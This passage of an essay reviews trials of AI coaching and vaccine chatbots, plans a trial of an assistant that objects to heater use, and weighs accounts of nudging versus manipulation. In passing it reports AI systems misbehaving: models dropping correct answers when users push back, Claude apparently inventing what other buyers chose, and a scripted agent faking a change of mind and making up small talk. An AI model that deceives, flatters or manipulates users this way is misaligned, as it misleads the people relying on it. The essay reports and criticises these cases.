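Some participants wanted the coach to challenge them more. It used *motivational interviewing*, a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for change instead of telling them what to do. One participant complained that it accepted whatever they proposed, which "no trainer worth their fee" would do. Another felt it was talking them out of exercising by offering to reduce the plan. Others liked its gentleness, so a more demanding coach might put some people off even if it suited others.

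Evidence from other exercise trials is thin. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared more and less empathetic coaches over six weeks. Average step counts rose more with the more empathetic ones, but only 13 people took part. The same paper cites a review of 19 trials in which older chatbots, without large language models, added an average of 735 steps a day. A 2026 review led by Harrison of AI-assisted exercise programmes in high-income countries found no strong evidence of benefit, though step counts may have risen. It found no trials that used large language models. A randomised trial of an AI coach, announced by Stanford University (2026), may help to fill this gap.

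A human coach is a more demanding comparison than an app. EMJ's *AI Program Matches Human Coaching in Diabetes Prevention* describes a US trial that compared an AI-led programme, delivered through an app and a connected scale, with remote human coaching in 368 overweight adults at risk of diabetes. After a year, 31.7 percent of the people referred to the AI programme had met targets such as losing at least 5 percent of their weight, which was comparable to the result for human coaching. The trial began in October 2021, before today's assistants existed, so it provides little evidence about conversation with a language model. But it lasted much longer than the other trials and shows that an automated programme can compete with human coaching, a realistic alternative.

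### Vaccinations and reminders

In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) randomised 180 school classes in Shanghai and Anhui Province. Families there had to pay for the vaccine themselves. It protects against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes almost all cervical cancers. For two weeks, parents in half the classes could use a GPT-4 chatbot that drew on information checked by health experts. The other parents received only the usual local promotion of the vaccine. The researchers checked official vaccination records to measure uptake.

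| Outcome after two weeks | Chatbot (1,294 parents) | Usual promotion (1,377 parents) |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter vaccinated, according to records | 17 (1.3%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Appointment booked, according to the parent | 75 (5.8%) | 24 (1.7%) |
| Parent consulted a health professional about it | 49.1% | 17.6% |
| Parent willing to have daughter vaccinated | 70.9% | 68.1% |

The main result, the combined rate of vaccinations and bookings, was 7.1 against 1.8 percent, a statistically significant difference. Few vaccinations were confirmed, but two weeks is a short time and the vaccine parents preferred was scarce. Willingness was similar in the two groups before the trial, and the change in it didn't differ significantly between them. As with the petitions, the programme seems to have got people to act on a view they already held.

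The chatbot may not account for the whole effect. Coordinators sent parents the link every four days, which also reminded them about the vaccine, and the other group received no such messages. Of the 1,051 parents whom the researchers could confirm as chatbot users, 69 (6.6 percent) had vaccinated or booked, compared with 23 (9.5 percent) of the other 243 parents in the same group. Some of those 243 may have used the chatbot under details that the researchers couldn't match, and the difference could be chance. Still, if the conversations had caused most of the effect, confirmed users should have had the higher rate. Dividing the effect by the share of users, as in the hospital experiment, would be unreliable here because the reminders could have influenced parents who never opened the chatbot.

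In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) set a harder test by comparing chatbots with government leaflets. They randomly assigned 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom to four groups. One group read the leaflets for at least three minutes, two chatted for at least three minutes with different versions of GPT-4o, and the fourth did neither. The researchers had told the model to encourage vaccination and given it each parent's main reason for holding back.

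Compared with doing nothing, the leaflet raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.53 standard deviations immediately afterwards. The ordinary chatbot raised it by 0.48, and a version limited to short, conversational replies by 0.33. After 45 days, only the leaflet still had a detectable effect (d = 0.17). Neither the leaflet nor the chatbots increased the number of parents who reported a vaccination or clicked on a link to book one. Nearly a third of parents gave no answer about their intentions at 45 days, and few children had been vaccinated by then, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect on vaccinations.

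The results of the two vaccination trials are compatible, because a single short conversation is a weaker programme than two weeks of access with repeated reminders. Sehgal and colleagues set the same minimum time for reading the leaflet and using the chatbot, so their trial is the better test of whether conversation adds anything to written information. To test this in Shanghai and Anhui, Hou and colleagues would have needed a third group of parents who received a link to a leaflet every four days.

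## How to design a test of a persuasive assistant

Several of the trials on energy, exercise and vaccination lacked the comparison group that would have shown what the assistant itself added, and many were short. *Behavior Change Content and Implementation of Large Language Model–Driven Conversational Agents*, a review of assistants for heart and metabolic disease, found that most tests were small and brief, and measured usability or perceived quality instead of lasting change.

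### Four published plans

In Finland, Pentikäinen, Strömmer and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of AI-Guided Exercise and a Smart Ring on Arterial Stiffness*, plan to test whether an AI coach can improve the arteries and fitness of inactive adults. Vandelanotte, Trost and colleagues (2025), in *MoveMentor*, plan to test whether an app that sends nudges makes Australian office workers more active. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot-Delivered Stage of Change–Tailored Web-Based Intervention to Promote Physical Activity*, plan to test whether a chatbot in Hong Kong is more helpful to inactive people aged 65 or over if it matches its advice to their readiness to change. Walsh, Dunne and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI-Supported Nutrition Application (WiseFood) in a Living Lab Context*, plan to study whether households in Ireland, Hungary and Slovenia will use a set of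 AI tools for healthy and sustainable eating, including a chatbot.

| Plan | Groups | Main outcome | Length | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentikäinen and colleagues | Smart ring with AI coach, ring with supervised interval training, or ring alone (55 each) | Arterial stiffness and maximal oxygen uptake | 12 weeks | Physician screens participants and can halt an injured person's programme |
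| Vandelanotte and colleagues | App and activity tracker, or waiting list (99 each) | Moderate or vigorous activity, by wrist sensor | 6 months | Excludes people with limiting impairments; ethics committee hears of any harm |
| Liang and colleagues | Matched or standard chatbot sessions (139 each) | Share who meet the World Health Organization's activity guideline | 12 weeks, then 6 months without the chatbot | Excludes people with dementia or signs that exercise may be unsafe |
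| Walsh and colleagues | One group of 300 households | Recruitment, retention, use and acceptance | 8 weeks | Excludes households with medical diets or food allergies |

The Finnish trial mainly compares two groups who wear the same Oura ring, one with the coach and one without. This is a good start, but the coach encourages two to three hours of moderate exercise a week, while the researchers ask the ring-only group to keep their activity unchanged. If the coached group ends up fitter, the trial will not show whether a leaflet recommending the same hours would have done as well. Outside researchers also couldn't repeat the trial exactly, because Oura runs the coach and keeps its code confidential.

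MoveMentor's algorithm learns by trial and error, keeping the nudges after which people are more active and phasing out the others. The trial could show whether the whole package works over six months, but not whether any benefit comes from the assistant, because only the app group gets a Fitbit tracker and the researchers excluded anyone who had used a tracker in the past year. Vandelanotte and colleagues argue that researchers should first test whether something this new works better than nothing. A third group with only a Fitbit would have let them test that and also what the assistant adds to the tracker.

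In the Hong Kong trial, both groups get a chatbot, which isolates the effect of matching the advice to the person. But if the groups do equally well, the results won't show whether both chatbots helped or neither did. The trial could also miss a moderate benefit, since Liang and colleagues chose the number of participants to detect a rise from 10 to 25 percent in the share who exercise enough. The trial's main strength is that the main measurement comes six months after the last session.

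The WiseFood study can show whether families keep using the tools, but it has only one group and relies on self-reported diets, so it can't show whether the tools change what families eat or throw away. Walsh and colleagues present it only as groundwork for larger trials. IWM's *AI and Climate Change*, another environmental project, randomly assigns people to different chatbots, but it measures climate concern, policy preferences and intentions rather than behavior.

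None of these plans tests whether an objection works. When people keep missing their daily activity goal, MoveMentor gradually lowers it.

### An assistant that objects to a heater

Suppose that a household has set itself the target of using a tenth less electricity this winter. One evening, someone wants a 1.5-kilowatt heater to run in the spare room from 9 p.m. until a guest arrives at 7 a.m. Running constantly, it would use 15 kWh. If it started at 5 a.m., it would use 3 kWh. A trial could compare four ways of handling this request:

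| Group | What happens |
|---|---|
| No assistant | The person sets an ordinary timer |
| Information only | The assistant gives both figures and sets the heater for 9 p.m. |
| Reasoned objection | The assistant gives both figures, then adds: "Starting at nine works against your target. Two hours should be enough to warm a small room. Shall I start at five?" |
| Nudge | The assistant gives both figures and shows the two start times, with 5 a.m. already selected |

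Because all three assistants supply the same facts, the difference between the objection and information groups measures the effect of arguing, and the difference between the nudge and information groups measures the effect of preselecting an option. Jörke and colleagues similarly kept their exercise app for everyone and removed only the language model for half. A calculator should produce the figures, since a language model that miscalculates could persuade people with a false number.

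Every household, including those that get no assistant, sets its target before the researchers assign it to a group, because setting a target may itself save electricity. The researchers assign whole households, since one meter serves everyone in the home. The person always makes the final decision about the heater. If the household relaxes or drops its target, the assistant has to adjust, or it will be defending a goal that nobody holds any more.

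The three assistants' replies should also match in tone and, as far as possible, in length. Researchers need to read a sample of conversations to check that the objecting assistant objected and that the information-only one didn't give advice. They should keep the model and instructions the same throughout the study, as Pentikäinen and colleagues plan to do with their coach.

### What to measure, and for how long

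The main outcome is daily metered electricity use. The assistant's own log would be misleading, because someone who is tired of objections may stop mentioning the heater and switch it on by hand. The main comparison should be the intention-to-treat effect, which includes households that delete the app in the first week, since the meter will still record their use.

The Beijing dormitory trial took readings for four weeks before sending its first message. The heater trial could take readings for eight weeks before introducing the assistant, twelve weeks while it is in use, and another twelve after the assistant is removed.

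The last twelve weeks matter because effects can fade quickly. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) cites two experiments in which conversations with ChatGPT reduced scepticism about climate change. About 36 percent of the effect remained after a month in one experiment, and none remained after two weeks in the other.

A larger trial could withdraw the assistant from a random half of each group and leave it with the others. In *The Short Run and Long Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, Allcott and Rogers (2012) studied an electricity-saving programme that dropped a random subset of households after two years, and they tracked those households' electricity use for two more. In the heater trial, the difference between the two halves would show how much of any saving depends on the assistant continuing to object.

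### How many households the trial needs

Suppose the researchers want to be able to detect a 5 percent cut in electricity use, and that use varies between households with a standard deviation of 30 percent of the mean. The standardised effect is then d = 5 ÷ 30, or about 0.17. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 565

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent *power*, which means that if the true cut is 5 percent, the trial has an 80 percent chance of producing a significant result.

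Much of the variation between households is there before the trial begins. A large family in a draughty house probably used a lot of electricity last month too. Adjusting for earlier use removes this predictable part, and the saving in numbers depends on r, the correlation between earlier and later use. If r is 0.8:

n = 565 × (1 − r²) = 565 × 0.36 ≈ 203

With four groups of 203 households, the trial needs 812 in total, or about 900 if one in ten drops out. Without the adjustment, it would need 2,260 even with no dropouts.

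Pentikäinen and colleagues make the same adjustment. Their pilot suggested a correlation of 0.86, which reduces the number of people they need per group from 193 to 50, or 55 with 10 percent added for dropouts. They calculate that they would need about 94 if the correlation is really 0.75. In the heater trial, a correlation of 0.6 would raise the requirement from 203 households per group to about 362. Researchers can avoid recruiting too few households by first checking the correlation in old meter readings.

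The assumed 5 percent cut is a bigger worry because it may be too large. *Nudging the Kingdom's Kilowatts* reports a six-month trial with 62,750 Saudi households. The most effective messages combined energy-saving tips with a comparison to other households, and reduced use by about 2 percent. A conversation might do better than a text message, but the objection also has to reduce use by more than telling people about the 15 kWh already does.

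| Cut to detect | Households per group, no adjustment | Households per group, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 565 | 203 |
| 2.5% | 2,260 | 814 |
| 2% | 3,530 | 1,270 |

Halving the effect that a trial is designed to detect quadruples the number of households it needs. A trial designed to detect a 2 percent cut would need more than 5,000 households across the four groups, so the researchers would probably have to work with an electricity company. A trial with 203 households per group would still be worth running, as long as nobody took a non-significant result as proof that objections don't work.

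These numbers also assume a single main comparison, which the researchers should name in their preregistration. The best choice is to compare an assistant that objects with one that only gives information. If they give three comparisons equal weight and apply the Bonferroni correction, they will need about a third more households.

### Consent, and asking people afterwards

People can't give informed consent to an influence they don't know about, but telling them may weaken its effect, so some researchers keep it secret. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using a search engine or an AI agent, without telling them about the commercial influence being tested.

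The heater trial needs less secrecy, because the household chose the target and could reasonably expect an assistant to help with it. Before assigning anyone, the researchers can tell every household that its assistant, if it gets one, may provide facts, argue against a plan or preselect an option that fits the target, without saying which version each household will get. All the adults in the home should agree to take part, since they share the heating and the meter.

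Everyone hears the same explanation, so it can't by itself create a difference between the groups. It may weaken the nudge, but an assistant that people knowingly install to save electricity would come with a similar explanation, so the weaker effect is the more useful one to measure. The reduction may also be small, since warning labels on sycophantic chatbots didn't reduce the chatbots' influence. To measure the reduction, researchers could show a random half of the nudge group a line beside the preselected time explaining why it is there, although this too would require more households.

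A lower meter reading doesn't show that people welcomed the influence. After the final reading, a researcher can show each household a few examples from its own log, such as the evening with the heater, and explain what the other versions would have done. The researcher then asks whether the household still wants to meet its target, and whether it would have agreed to this kind of influence if it had known exactly how the influence worked. The researcher should ask these questions before telling the household how much electricity it saved, because a pleasing result could bias the answers.

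Each household also chooses whether to keep the assistant with its objections or nudges switched on or off, with neither option preselected. This choice is better evidence than a rating people might give a researcher out of politeness. Households that deleted the app also need to answer the questions, since they may include the people who disliked it most.

Even sincere approval is hard to interpret, because the influence may have changed what people want. Researchers can look for signs of this by giving households that had no assistant the same explanation and asking them the same question, whether they would have agreed to the nudging in advance. Suppose 80 percent of the nudge group say yes, compared with 50 percent of those who only read about it. Experience may have reassured people, or twelve weeks of nudging may have made them less inclined to mind. The trial couldn't separate these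 explanations, but without the comparison researchers would report the 80 percent as simple endorsement.

### When to stop

An assistant that persuades people to use less heating could leave them too cold. The researchers should exclude homes with babies or with medical equipment that runs on electricity, and put a temperature sensor in each participating home. They could bar the assistant from arguing against heating whenever the sensor reads below 18°C. If a home stays below 16°C all night, or if anyone in it reports feeling ill or distressed, staff switch off the assistant's objections or nudges the same day and telephone the household, but keep the household's readings in the analysis.

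The whole trial needs a stopping rule as well. Pentikäinen and colleagues can stop the programme for one injured person, but they set no rule for ending the trial itself. They consider an independent monitoring committee unnecessary because the exercise is low-risk, and Vandelanotte and colleagues have none because their trial is small. In the heater trial, one cold home would prove little, and staff who deal with households one at a time could easily miss a pattern.

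An independent committee could count the cold homes in each group every four weeks. It would pause the objections if the objection group had so many more cold homes than the information group that chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in 20. With groups of equal size, ten cold homes against three would be enough. Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm above one in 20, but a false alarm would only pause the objections while the committee investigates the cold homes in that group. If it finds that people turned the heating down because the assistant persuaded them to, the objections should not resume.

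## What separates a nudge from manipulation

In the proposed heater trial, one assistant argues for a 5 a.m. start and another preselects it. Someone in the household might call either assistant manipulative, and a lower electricity bill wouldn't disprove it. Philosophers have proposed several ways to tell a nudge from manipulation, but they disagree about some of the replies an assistant could give to the user with the angry message to their sister, especially the frightening one, which describes their mother's next birthday with an empty chair.

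### An easy way out and a public defence

Thaler and Sunstein's definition requires that a nudge be easy and cheap to avoid. In *Nudge*, they also propose a *publicity principle*, taken from the philosopher John Rawls, under which a government should not choose a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend openly to its citizens. For an assistant, the principle applies to the developer instead of the government.

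The best argument from defenders of nudging, as Hansen and Jespersen summarise it in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, is that the setting of a decision always influences people, so opposing nudges as such makes no sense. An assistant, for example, has to put one button above the other. But this shows only that some influence is unavoidable. The developer could leave both buttons unselected, and an assistant doesn't have to mention an empty chair.

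The frightening reply meets the first condition because the user can still get the polished message by answering "yes". It may also meet the second, since a developer could announce that its assistant uses vivid pictures to stop people from sending messages they will regret, and some customers would approve. Thaler and Sunstein offer these as conditions for acceptable nudging, not as a definition of manipulation, but if scaring the user is manipulative, the two conditions don't rule it out.

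The first condition also raises the question of whether people can avoid an influence they haven't noticed. As its title indicates, *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* (2023) argues that people can resist a nudge that isn't transparent. It disputes the argument that a nudge is permissible only if people can easily resist it, that they can resist it only if they can easily become aware of it, and that they can become aware of it only if it is transparent. Habit may be enough for resistance, as when someone reviews every preselected box before pressing "continue" and never wonders who selected it.

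### Influence that people can't see

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily notice it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision.

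The case for this account rests on who is making the decision. Users can take the assistant's aim into account, ask for its reasons and discount them only if they know that it wants to stop the message. The account also clearly separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open. *Autonomy and online manipulation* disputes the further claim that manipulation causes a loss of autonomy. It argues that a manipulated person can still be fully autonomous, so a claim that a technology reduces autonomy needs separate evidence.

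It is less clear exactly what has to be hidden. A user can see a preselected "Save for tomorrow" button but may not know why the developer preselected it or that people tend to keep preselected options. The empty chair is visible and its purpose is fairly obvious, so on this account the frightening reply probably isn't manipulation.

Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation can be just as open, and borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father Mike considers too dangerous. All weekend he repeats that he and her mother will be "sick with fear" if she goes, knowing that this will make her feel guilty, and she cancels. Susser and colleagues deny that such guilt trips are manipulation. In their view, either Janice could not resist and Mike coerced her, or she could have resisted and gave in to a bad reason. Neither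 description fits well, because Mike threatens nothing and the second leaves out that he kept making her feel guilty until she gave in.

### Influence chosen because it works

Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, instead proposes an "indifference view", in which manipulation is influence that aims at a goal by a method the influencer did not choose for its ability to reveal reasons to the other person. The influencer need not intend to deceive or harm anyone, or even have intentions, as long as the influence has a function. For example, a video site's recommendation system picks whatever keeps people watching, whether or not they have reason to watch it.

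The account's main advantage for judging assistants is that nobody has to settle whether a language model intends anything. The empty chair is manipulative if the assistant uses it because fear stops people from sending messages, but not if the assistant uses it to point out a real risk that the user has overlooked. Klenk suggests comparing the actual message with the one that someone trying to reveal reasons would have chosen. Here that might be a sentence that leaves out the chair and mentions the nephew's fever and how long the sister could remember the insult.

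The philosopher Moti Gorin describes a politician who gives voters good arguments only because she thinks they will win her the election. Klenk accepts that she is manipulating the voters. This is hard to believe, since they hear sound reasons, can check them and may decide just as they would have after hearing a sincere candidate. By the same account, an assistant that objects honestly only because honest objections earn high ratings would be manipulative, even if a well-meaning assistant used the same words. Indifference seems more useful as a warning about future behaviour, because the politician would switch to lies as soon as they worked better. Klenk acknowledges that the account could classify too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

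The table applies the three approaches to four possible replies.

| Reply to the user | Easy exit and publicity | Hidden influence | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objection with true reasons | Acceptable | Not manipulation | Manipulation only if chosen just because it works |
| "Save for tomorrow", preselected | Acceptable if the developer would defend it openly | Manipulation if the user can't easily tell what is steering them | Manipulation if chosen because inattentive users will leave it alone |
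| "Most people wait a day", with no data behind it | Fails the publicity principle | Manipulation, since the user can't see that the claim is invented | Manipulation |
| Picture of the empty chair | May meet both conditions | Not manipulation if its purpose is obvious | Manipulation if chosen for its effect |

Only the invented statistic fails under every approach. Sunstein warns against judging nudges in the abstract, because a fair objection to defaults may not apply to warnings. The other three rows support his point.

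### Whether a nudged person can still reason well

Parmer (2023) addresses a different worry about nudges, arguing in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (*Ergo*) that they need not stop people from thinking properly. For Parmer, a nudge is a feature of a situation that lets people use a mental shortcut they already have, such as doing nothing when they don't know enough to make an informed choice. A preselected "Save for tomorrow" lets an unsure user follow that shortcut. Plain information doesn't enable a shortcut, so Parmer, unlike Sunstein, would probably not count a reasoned warning as a nudge.

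People who use a shortcut can still reason well if it suits the situation and they are able to set it aside. Leaving a default alone is sensible when whoever chose it knows more than the user does, and a developer may well know that most anger fades overnight. The user can still overrule the shortcut if they have a stronger reason to send the message now, perhaps because the sister is about to decide about Christmas. They can also overrule it if they realise that the company chose the default to make people open the app again the next day, which gives them no reason to wait. This defence of nudging fails if such thoughts don't interrupt the shortcut, and Parmer knows of no study that directly tests whether they do.

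But reasoning well doesn't protect people from a designer whose aims differ from theirs. Parmer imagines a grocer who puts high-profit snacks at the entrance and better snacks, at about the same price, by the tills. Customers take the first snack that seems good enough. This is a reasonable way to choose, and the grocer profits by relying on it. Parmer calls this manipulation, even though nobody has disrupted the customers' reasoning.

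A company that wants the user to open its app again could exploit the user's good sense in the same way. But the angry user may be better off for having waited, while the grocer's customers go home with worse snacks. Parmer's worry is therefore most serious when the designer's interests conflict with the user's. This doesn't settle whose goals an assistant should serve in such a conflict.

### Influence from an unequal partner

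A friend who objected to the message might change their mind after hearing what the sister did last year. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (Monti, 2026) argues that a chatbot can't take part in a discussion this way. It draws on Jürgen Habermas's *discourse ethics*, in which people justify moral norms by reaching agreement in real discussion. Each participant makes claims about what is true, right or sincerely felt, answers for them, and may revise their view.

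According to Monti, a language model can produce the sentences of a discussion but isn't a participant in it. It has no family and no feelings to be sincere about, and it can't question the rules that its developers have set. Yet its choice of words can change how users understand their own needs and wants, so it may convince a user even though it can't be convinced itself. The models that Alnasser and colleagues tested fit this description to some extent, since they sometimes gave up a correct answer just because the user called it false, without asking for a reason as a person weighing reasons would have.

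But unequal influence isn't necessarily wrongful. A leaflet about family quarrels can't be convinced of anything either, and nobody calls it manipulative for that. The user needs to be able to check the assistant's reasons, in this case by finding out whether the nephew had a fever. Monti concedes that a chatbot would come closer to reasoned dialogue if it explained its statements, for example by showing its sources, though it still wouldn't be an equal partner. For a single piece of advice, a checkable explanation may be all that matters.

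Monti's argument is stronger when applied to millions of conversations, because the people who decide which values an assistant expresses are not present in any of them. If a popular assistant described every family quarrel in terms of personal boundaries, its users might find it harder to think about their own in terms of duty or forgiveness, even if no single reply misled them.

### A second agent that acts out a change of mind

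*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) tested whether people would follow an AI agent that appeared to be persuaded alongside them. In the study, 480 people in Japan discussed healthy eating by text with a persuading agent for five turns. In three of the four groups, a second agent called Yuu joined the conversation and began by raising doubts. In two of these groups, Yuu's instructions changed at the third turn, and it accepted the persuader's view. Yuu had made friendly small talk with some participants beforehand.

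The table shows, in points on a five-point scale, how much more or less people's attitudes changed than in the group with only the persuader.

| Second agent | Difference from persuader alone | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Small talk, then agreement | +0.27 | No |
| Agreement without small talk | −0.16 | No |
| Small talk, but no agreement | −0.36 | Yes |

Sasaki and Inaba conclude that Yuu's agreement made persuasion more effective. It was more effective than when Yuu chatted first and kept doubting, but not clearly more effective than when Yuu was absent. The evidence better supports the conclusion that a sceptical companion makes persuasion less effective. The measure is also odd, because people first reported how they ate and afterwards how they would like to eat. Someone the conversation hadn't influenced could therefore seem to have changed, though this was equally true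 in every group.

A robot icon showed participants that Yuu was a program. They couldn't see that it would agree on cue, or that its instructions described even its doubts as a way to help the persuader. Yuu also made up some of its small talk. In one published conversation, it claimed to keep old T-shirts for cleaning because it couldn't bring itself to throw them away.

If a health app used the same technique, users could easily ignore Yuu, but the developer might struggle to defend the performance in public. Susser and colleagues would call it manipulation because the script is hidden. It is also manipulation on Klenk's account, for a better reason. A change of mind is usually some evidence that the argument was good, but Yuu would have agreed with a bad one at the same moment. Parmer's defence of shortcuts doesn't justify the technique either, because following other people is sensible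 only if they have thought about the question. The advice about eating may have been sound, but Yuu's agreement gave people no further reason to accept it.

A label such as "Yuu will agree halfway through" would end the secrecy and remove most of the objection from Susser and colleagues. On Klenk's account of manipulation, the performance would still be manipulative if the developer kept it because people went on following Yuu. They might well do so, since warning labels didn't make sycophantic chatbots less influential. Klenk's verdict is more convincing here, because people still learn nothing about food from a trick that works despite its label. The developer could instead drop the staged conversion and let Yuu raise common doubts for the persuader to answer.

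### Two ways to word a health reminder

*Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) examines a chatbot that helps people recover at home after a stroke. Most assistants that encourage healthy behaviour have a simpler task, such as reminding someone to exercise. The paper pairs an acceptable nudge with a manipulative message for each of six principles.

| Principle | What the acceptable version does | Manipulative version |
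|---|---|---|
| Respect for autonomy | Asks whether to start hand exercises now or later | "Start your hand exercises now or your recovery will fail." |
| Transparency | Explains that the exercises are part of the patient's plan | "You should do your exercises now." |
| Truthfulness | Explains that a questionnaire helps to track recovery | "90% of patients like you never skip their exercise." |
| Proportionality | Presents medication as a support to recovery | "Taking your medication ensures you will never have another stroke." |
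| Care with vulnerable people | Suggests a shorter session if the patient is tired | "If you skip exercises, you are failing your family." |
| The user's own goals | Mentions the patient's goal of walking every day | "You should be walking 10,000 steps a day, get going." |

A patient can easily ignore any of these messages, so ease of refusal doesn't distinguish the two columns. Secrecy distinguishes only some of the messages. A patient who is promised that medication prevents another stroke isn't told that the promise is false, but the remark about failing one's family is as open as Mike's guilt trip.

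The word "manipulative" also covers different faults here. In Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), Barnhill recommends asking what concern people are expressing when they call an influence manipulative, instead of arguing over whether it fits a definition. The promise about strokes is false and could lead a patient to ignore new symptoms. The concern with the message about the family is that it makes someone who is already ill feel guilty. "You should do your exercises now" is merely blunt. It gives no reason, but a patient who knows the plan may not need one, and the developer could add one in half a sentence. Whether the law would forbid any of these messages is a separate question, since the European Union's ban on manipulative AI also depends on likely harm.

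The pairs would be more instructive if the two messages in each differed in only one feature. The first manipulative message removes the choice of time, makes a frightening prediction and exaggerates, so it is unclear which of these makes it manipulative. The acceptable version also steers the patient, because "Now or later?" leaves out "not today", and a tired patient may feel less free to refuse than the principle intends.

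Sometimes the wording of a message isn't enough to show whether it is a nudge or manipulation. Suppose the chatbot tells a patient, "Most people on this plan did their exercises yesterday." If the records support this, and the patient has been wondering whether the plan is realistic, the message gives them a reason to keep going. If a language model made it up, as Claude apparently did when it described what other coffee buyers had chosen, the message is deceptive. To tell the difference, a reviewer would need the records and the chatbot's instructions as well as the message.

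### Open objections, silent defaults and pressure

An open objection with reasons is usually easier to justify than a silent default, because the user can check the reasons and dispute them. For example, a user can correct an assistant that is wrong about a nephew's fever, but a preselected button contains no claim to correct.

But openness doesn't guarantee that people will reason well. In the quiz experiments, GPT-4.5 argued openly and still talked many confident students out of correct answers. A speaker can also steer people by choosing which true statements to make. Parmer describes a surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation. The surgeon can say either that the operation leaves four in five patients free of cancer for at least five years or that one in five still has cancer afterwards. The facts are the same, but the first version makes consent more likely, so an honest adviser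 could give both.

A default can also come with an explanation. A household that wants to save electricity might prefer a preselected 5 a.m. start, with a line explaining the choice, to an argument every evening. The explanation gives them the same reason in less time, and they can change the setting without having to justify it.

An objection turns into pressure when the assistant keeps objecting after it has run out of reasons. The first time Mike says that he and Janice's mother will be sick with fear, he may be telling her something true that she ought to consider. By the fifth time, he is telling her nothing new and making it more unpleasant to refuse. Klenk's account can explain the difference, since Mike may at first be trying to reveal what he takes to be a reason, but that aim can't explain why he repeats it. The can-tower robot similarly went from stating a reason to sobbing.

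An assistant could avoid this by objecting to the angry message once, explaining why, and then polishing it if the user still wants to send it. It would have grounds to object again if something changed, such as the sister sending a photograph of the thermometer. Slavkovik and colleagues propose, for ethical refusals, that users must argue with the assistant before they can override it, which makes its objections harder to reject. That may be justified for a phishing email that could cost strangers their savings, but is harder to justify for a rude message to a sister.

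The heater case is less clear, because the household has asked for help with a target and makes a new decision each evening. It may be useful for the assistant to object again the next night if the weather is milder or the guest has left. If someone has already explained that the guest is ill and needs a warm room, repeating the figures would only make them defend the same decision again.

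## The case for and against assistants that steer people for their own good

The household with the heater chose its own target and asked for help meeting it. Cass Sunstein proposes assistants that would go further and correct mistakes people haven't noticed. A *choice engine*, in his term, uses information about a person to recommend what they should choose. A web form that suggests a breed of dog would qualify, but Sunstein is mainly interested in AI systems for larger decisions, such as pensions and cars.

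The case for assistants that steer people starts with the problems of treating everyone alike. Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, cites evidence that calorie labels have more effect on people with good self-control than on people who struggle with it. Some households would pay *not* to receive reports on their energy use. A label can therefore improve the average diet and still do more harm than good, if it mostly changes what healthy eaters order and makes everyone else ashamed. A choice engine, which tailors its steering to each person, could help the people who need it and leave the others alone.

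A mildly paternalistic assistant only recommends options. A moderately paternalistic one puts obstacles in the way of choices it rates as bad, such as extra clicks or an "are you sure?" message, and a highly paternalistic one blocks those choices. Sunstein generally favours leaving people free to choose, because people want different things. But in *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (2026), he accepts that the case for bans grows stronger when nearly everyone makes the same mistake.

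The proposal has broadened over time. Sunstein (2024), in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, dealt with internalities, the harm that people do to their future selves. Later versions, including Sunstein (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the book *Manipulation*, added harm to others. Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, defends the idea on the terms of the liberal thinkers John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, who valued free choice partly because people know their own circumstances best. Sunstein argues that a choice engine can supply the knowledge people lack and still respect their freedom to choose.

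### One car, corrected twice

Sunstein's example is a car that costs $800 more than the alternative but saves $8,000 over ten years. Buyers may reject it because of *present bias*, which means giving the future less weight than any reasonable discount rate would justify. Sunstein cites an estimate that car buyers treat a dollar of future fuel costs, discounted at 4 percent a year, like 16 to 39 cents on the purchase price.

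By that estimate, even a buyer this short-sighted would choose the efficient car in the example without help. Saving $800 a year for ten years is worth about $6,500 today. The buyer would value it at only $1,000 to $2,500, but that is still more than the extra $800 the car costs. The choice engine matters when the extra price is higher. In the invented figures below, a hybrid offers the same fuel saving for an extra $3,000. The figures discount future amounts at 4 percent and value climate damage at Sunstein's illustrative $100 per ton of carbon.

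| | Petrol | Hybrid | Electric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $30,000 | $33,000 | $35,800 |
| Fuel or electricity for ten years | $13,600 | $7,100 | $4,700 |
| **Cost to the buyer** | $43,600 | $40,100 | $40,500 |
| Climate damage | $3,500 | $1,800 | $1,100 |
| **Cost including climate damage** | $47,100 | $41,900 | $41,600 |

The short-sighted buyer picks the petrol car. An engine can correct this internality (a cost people impose on their future selves) by asking how far the buyer drives, calculating the third row and recommending the hybrid, which leaves the buyer $3,500 better off. The engine can also take the buyer's tastes into account. The Regulatory Review's *Harnessing AI to Combat Climate Change* (2024) describes Sunstein's engine suggesting a fairly efficient petrol car to someone who doesn't want an electric one.

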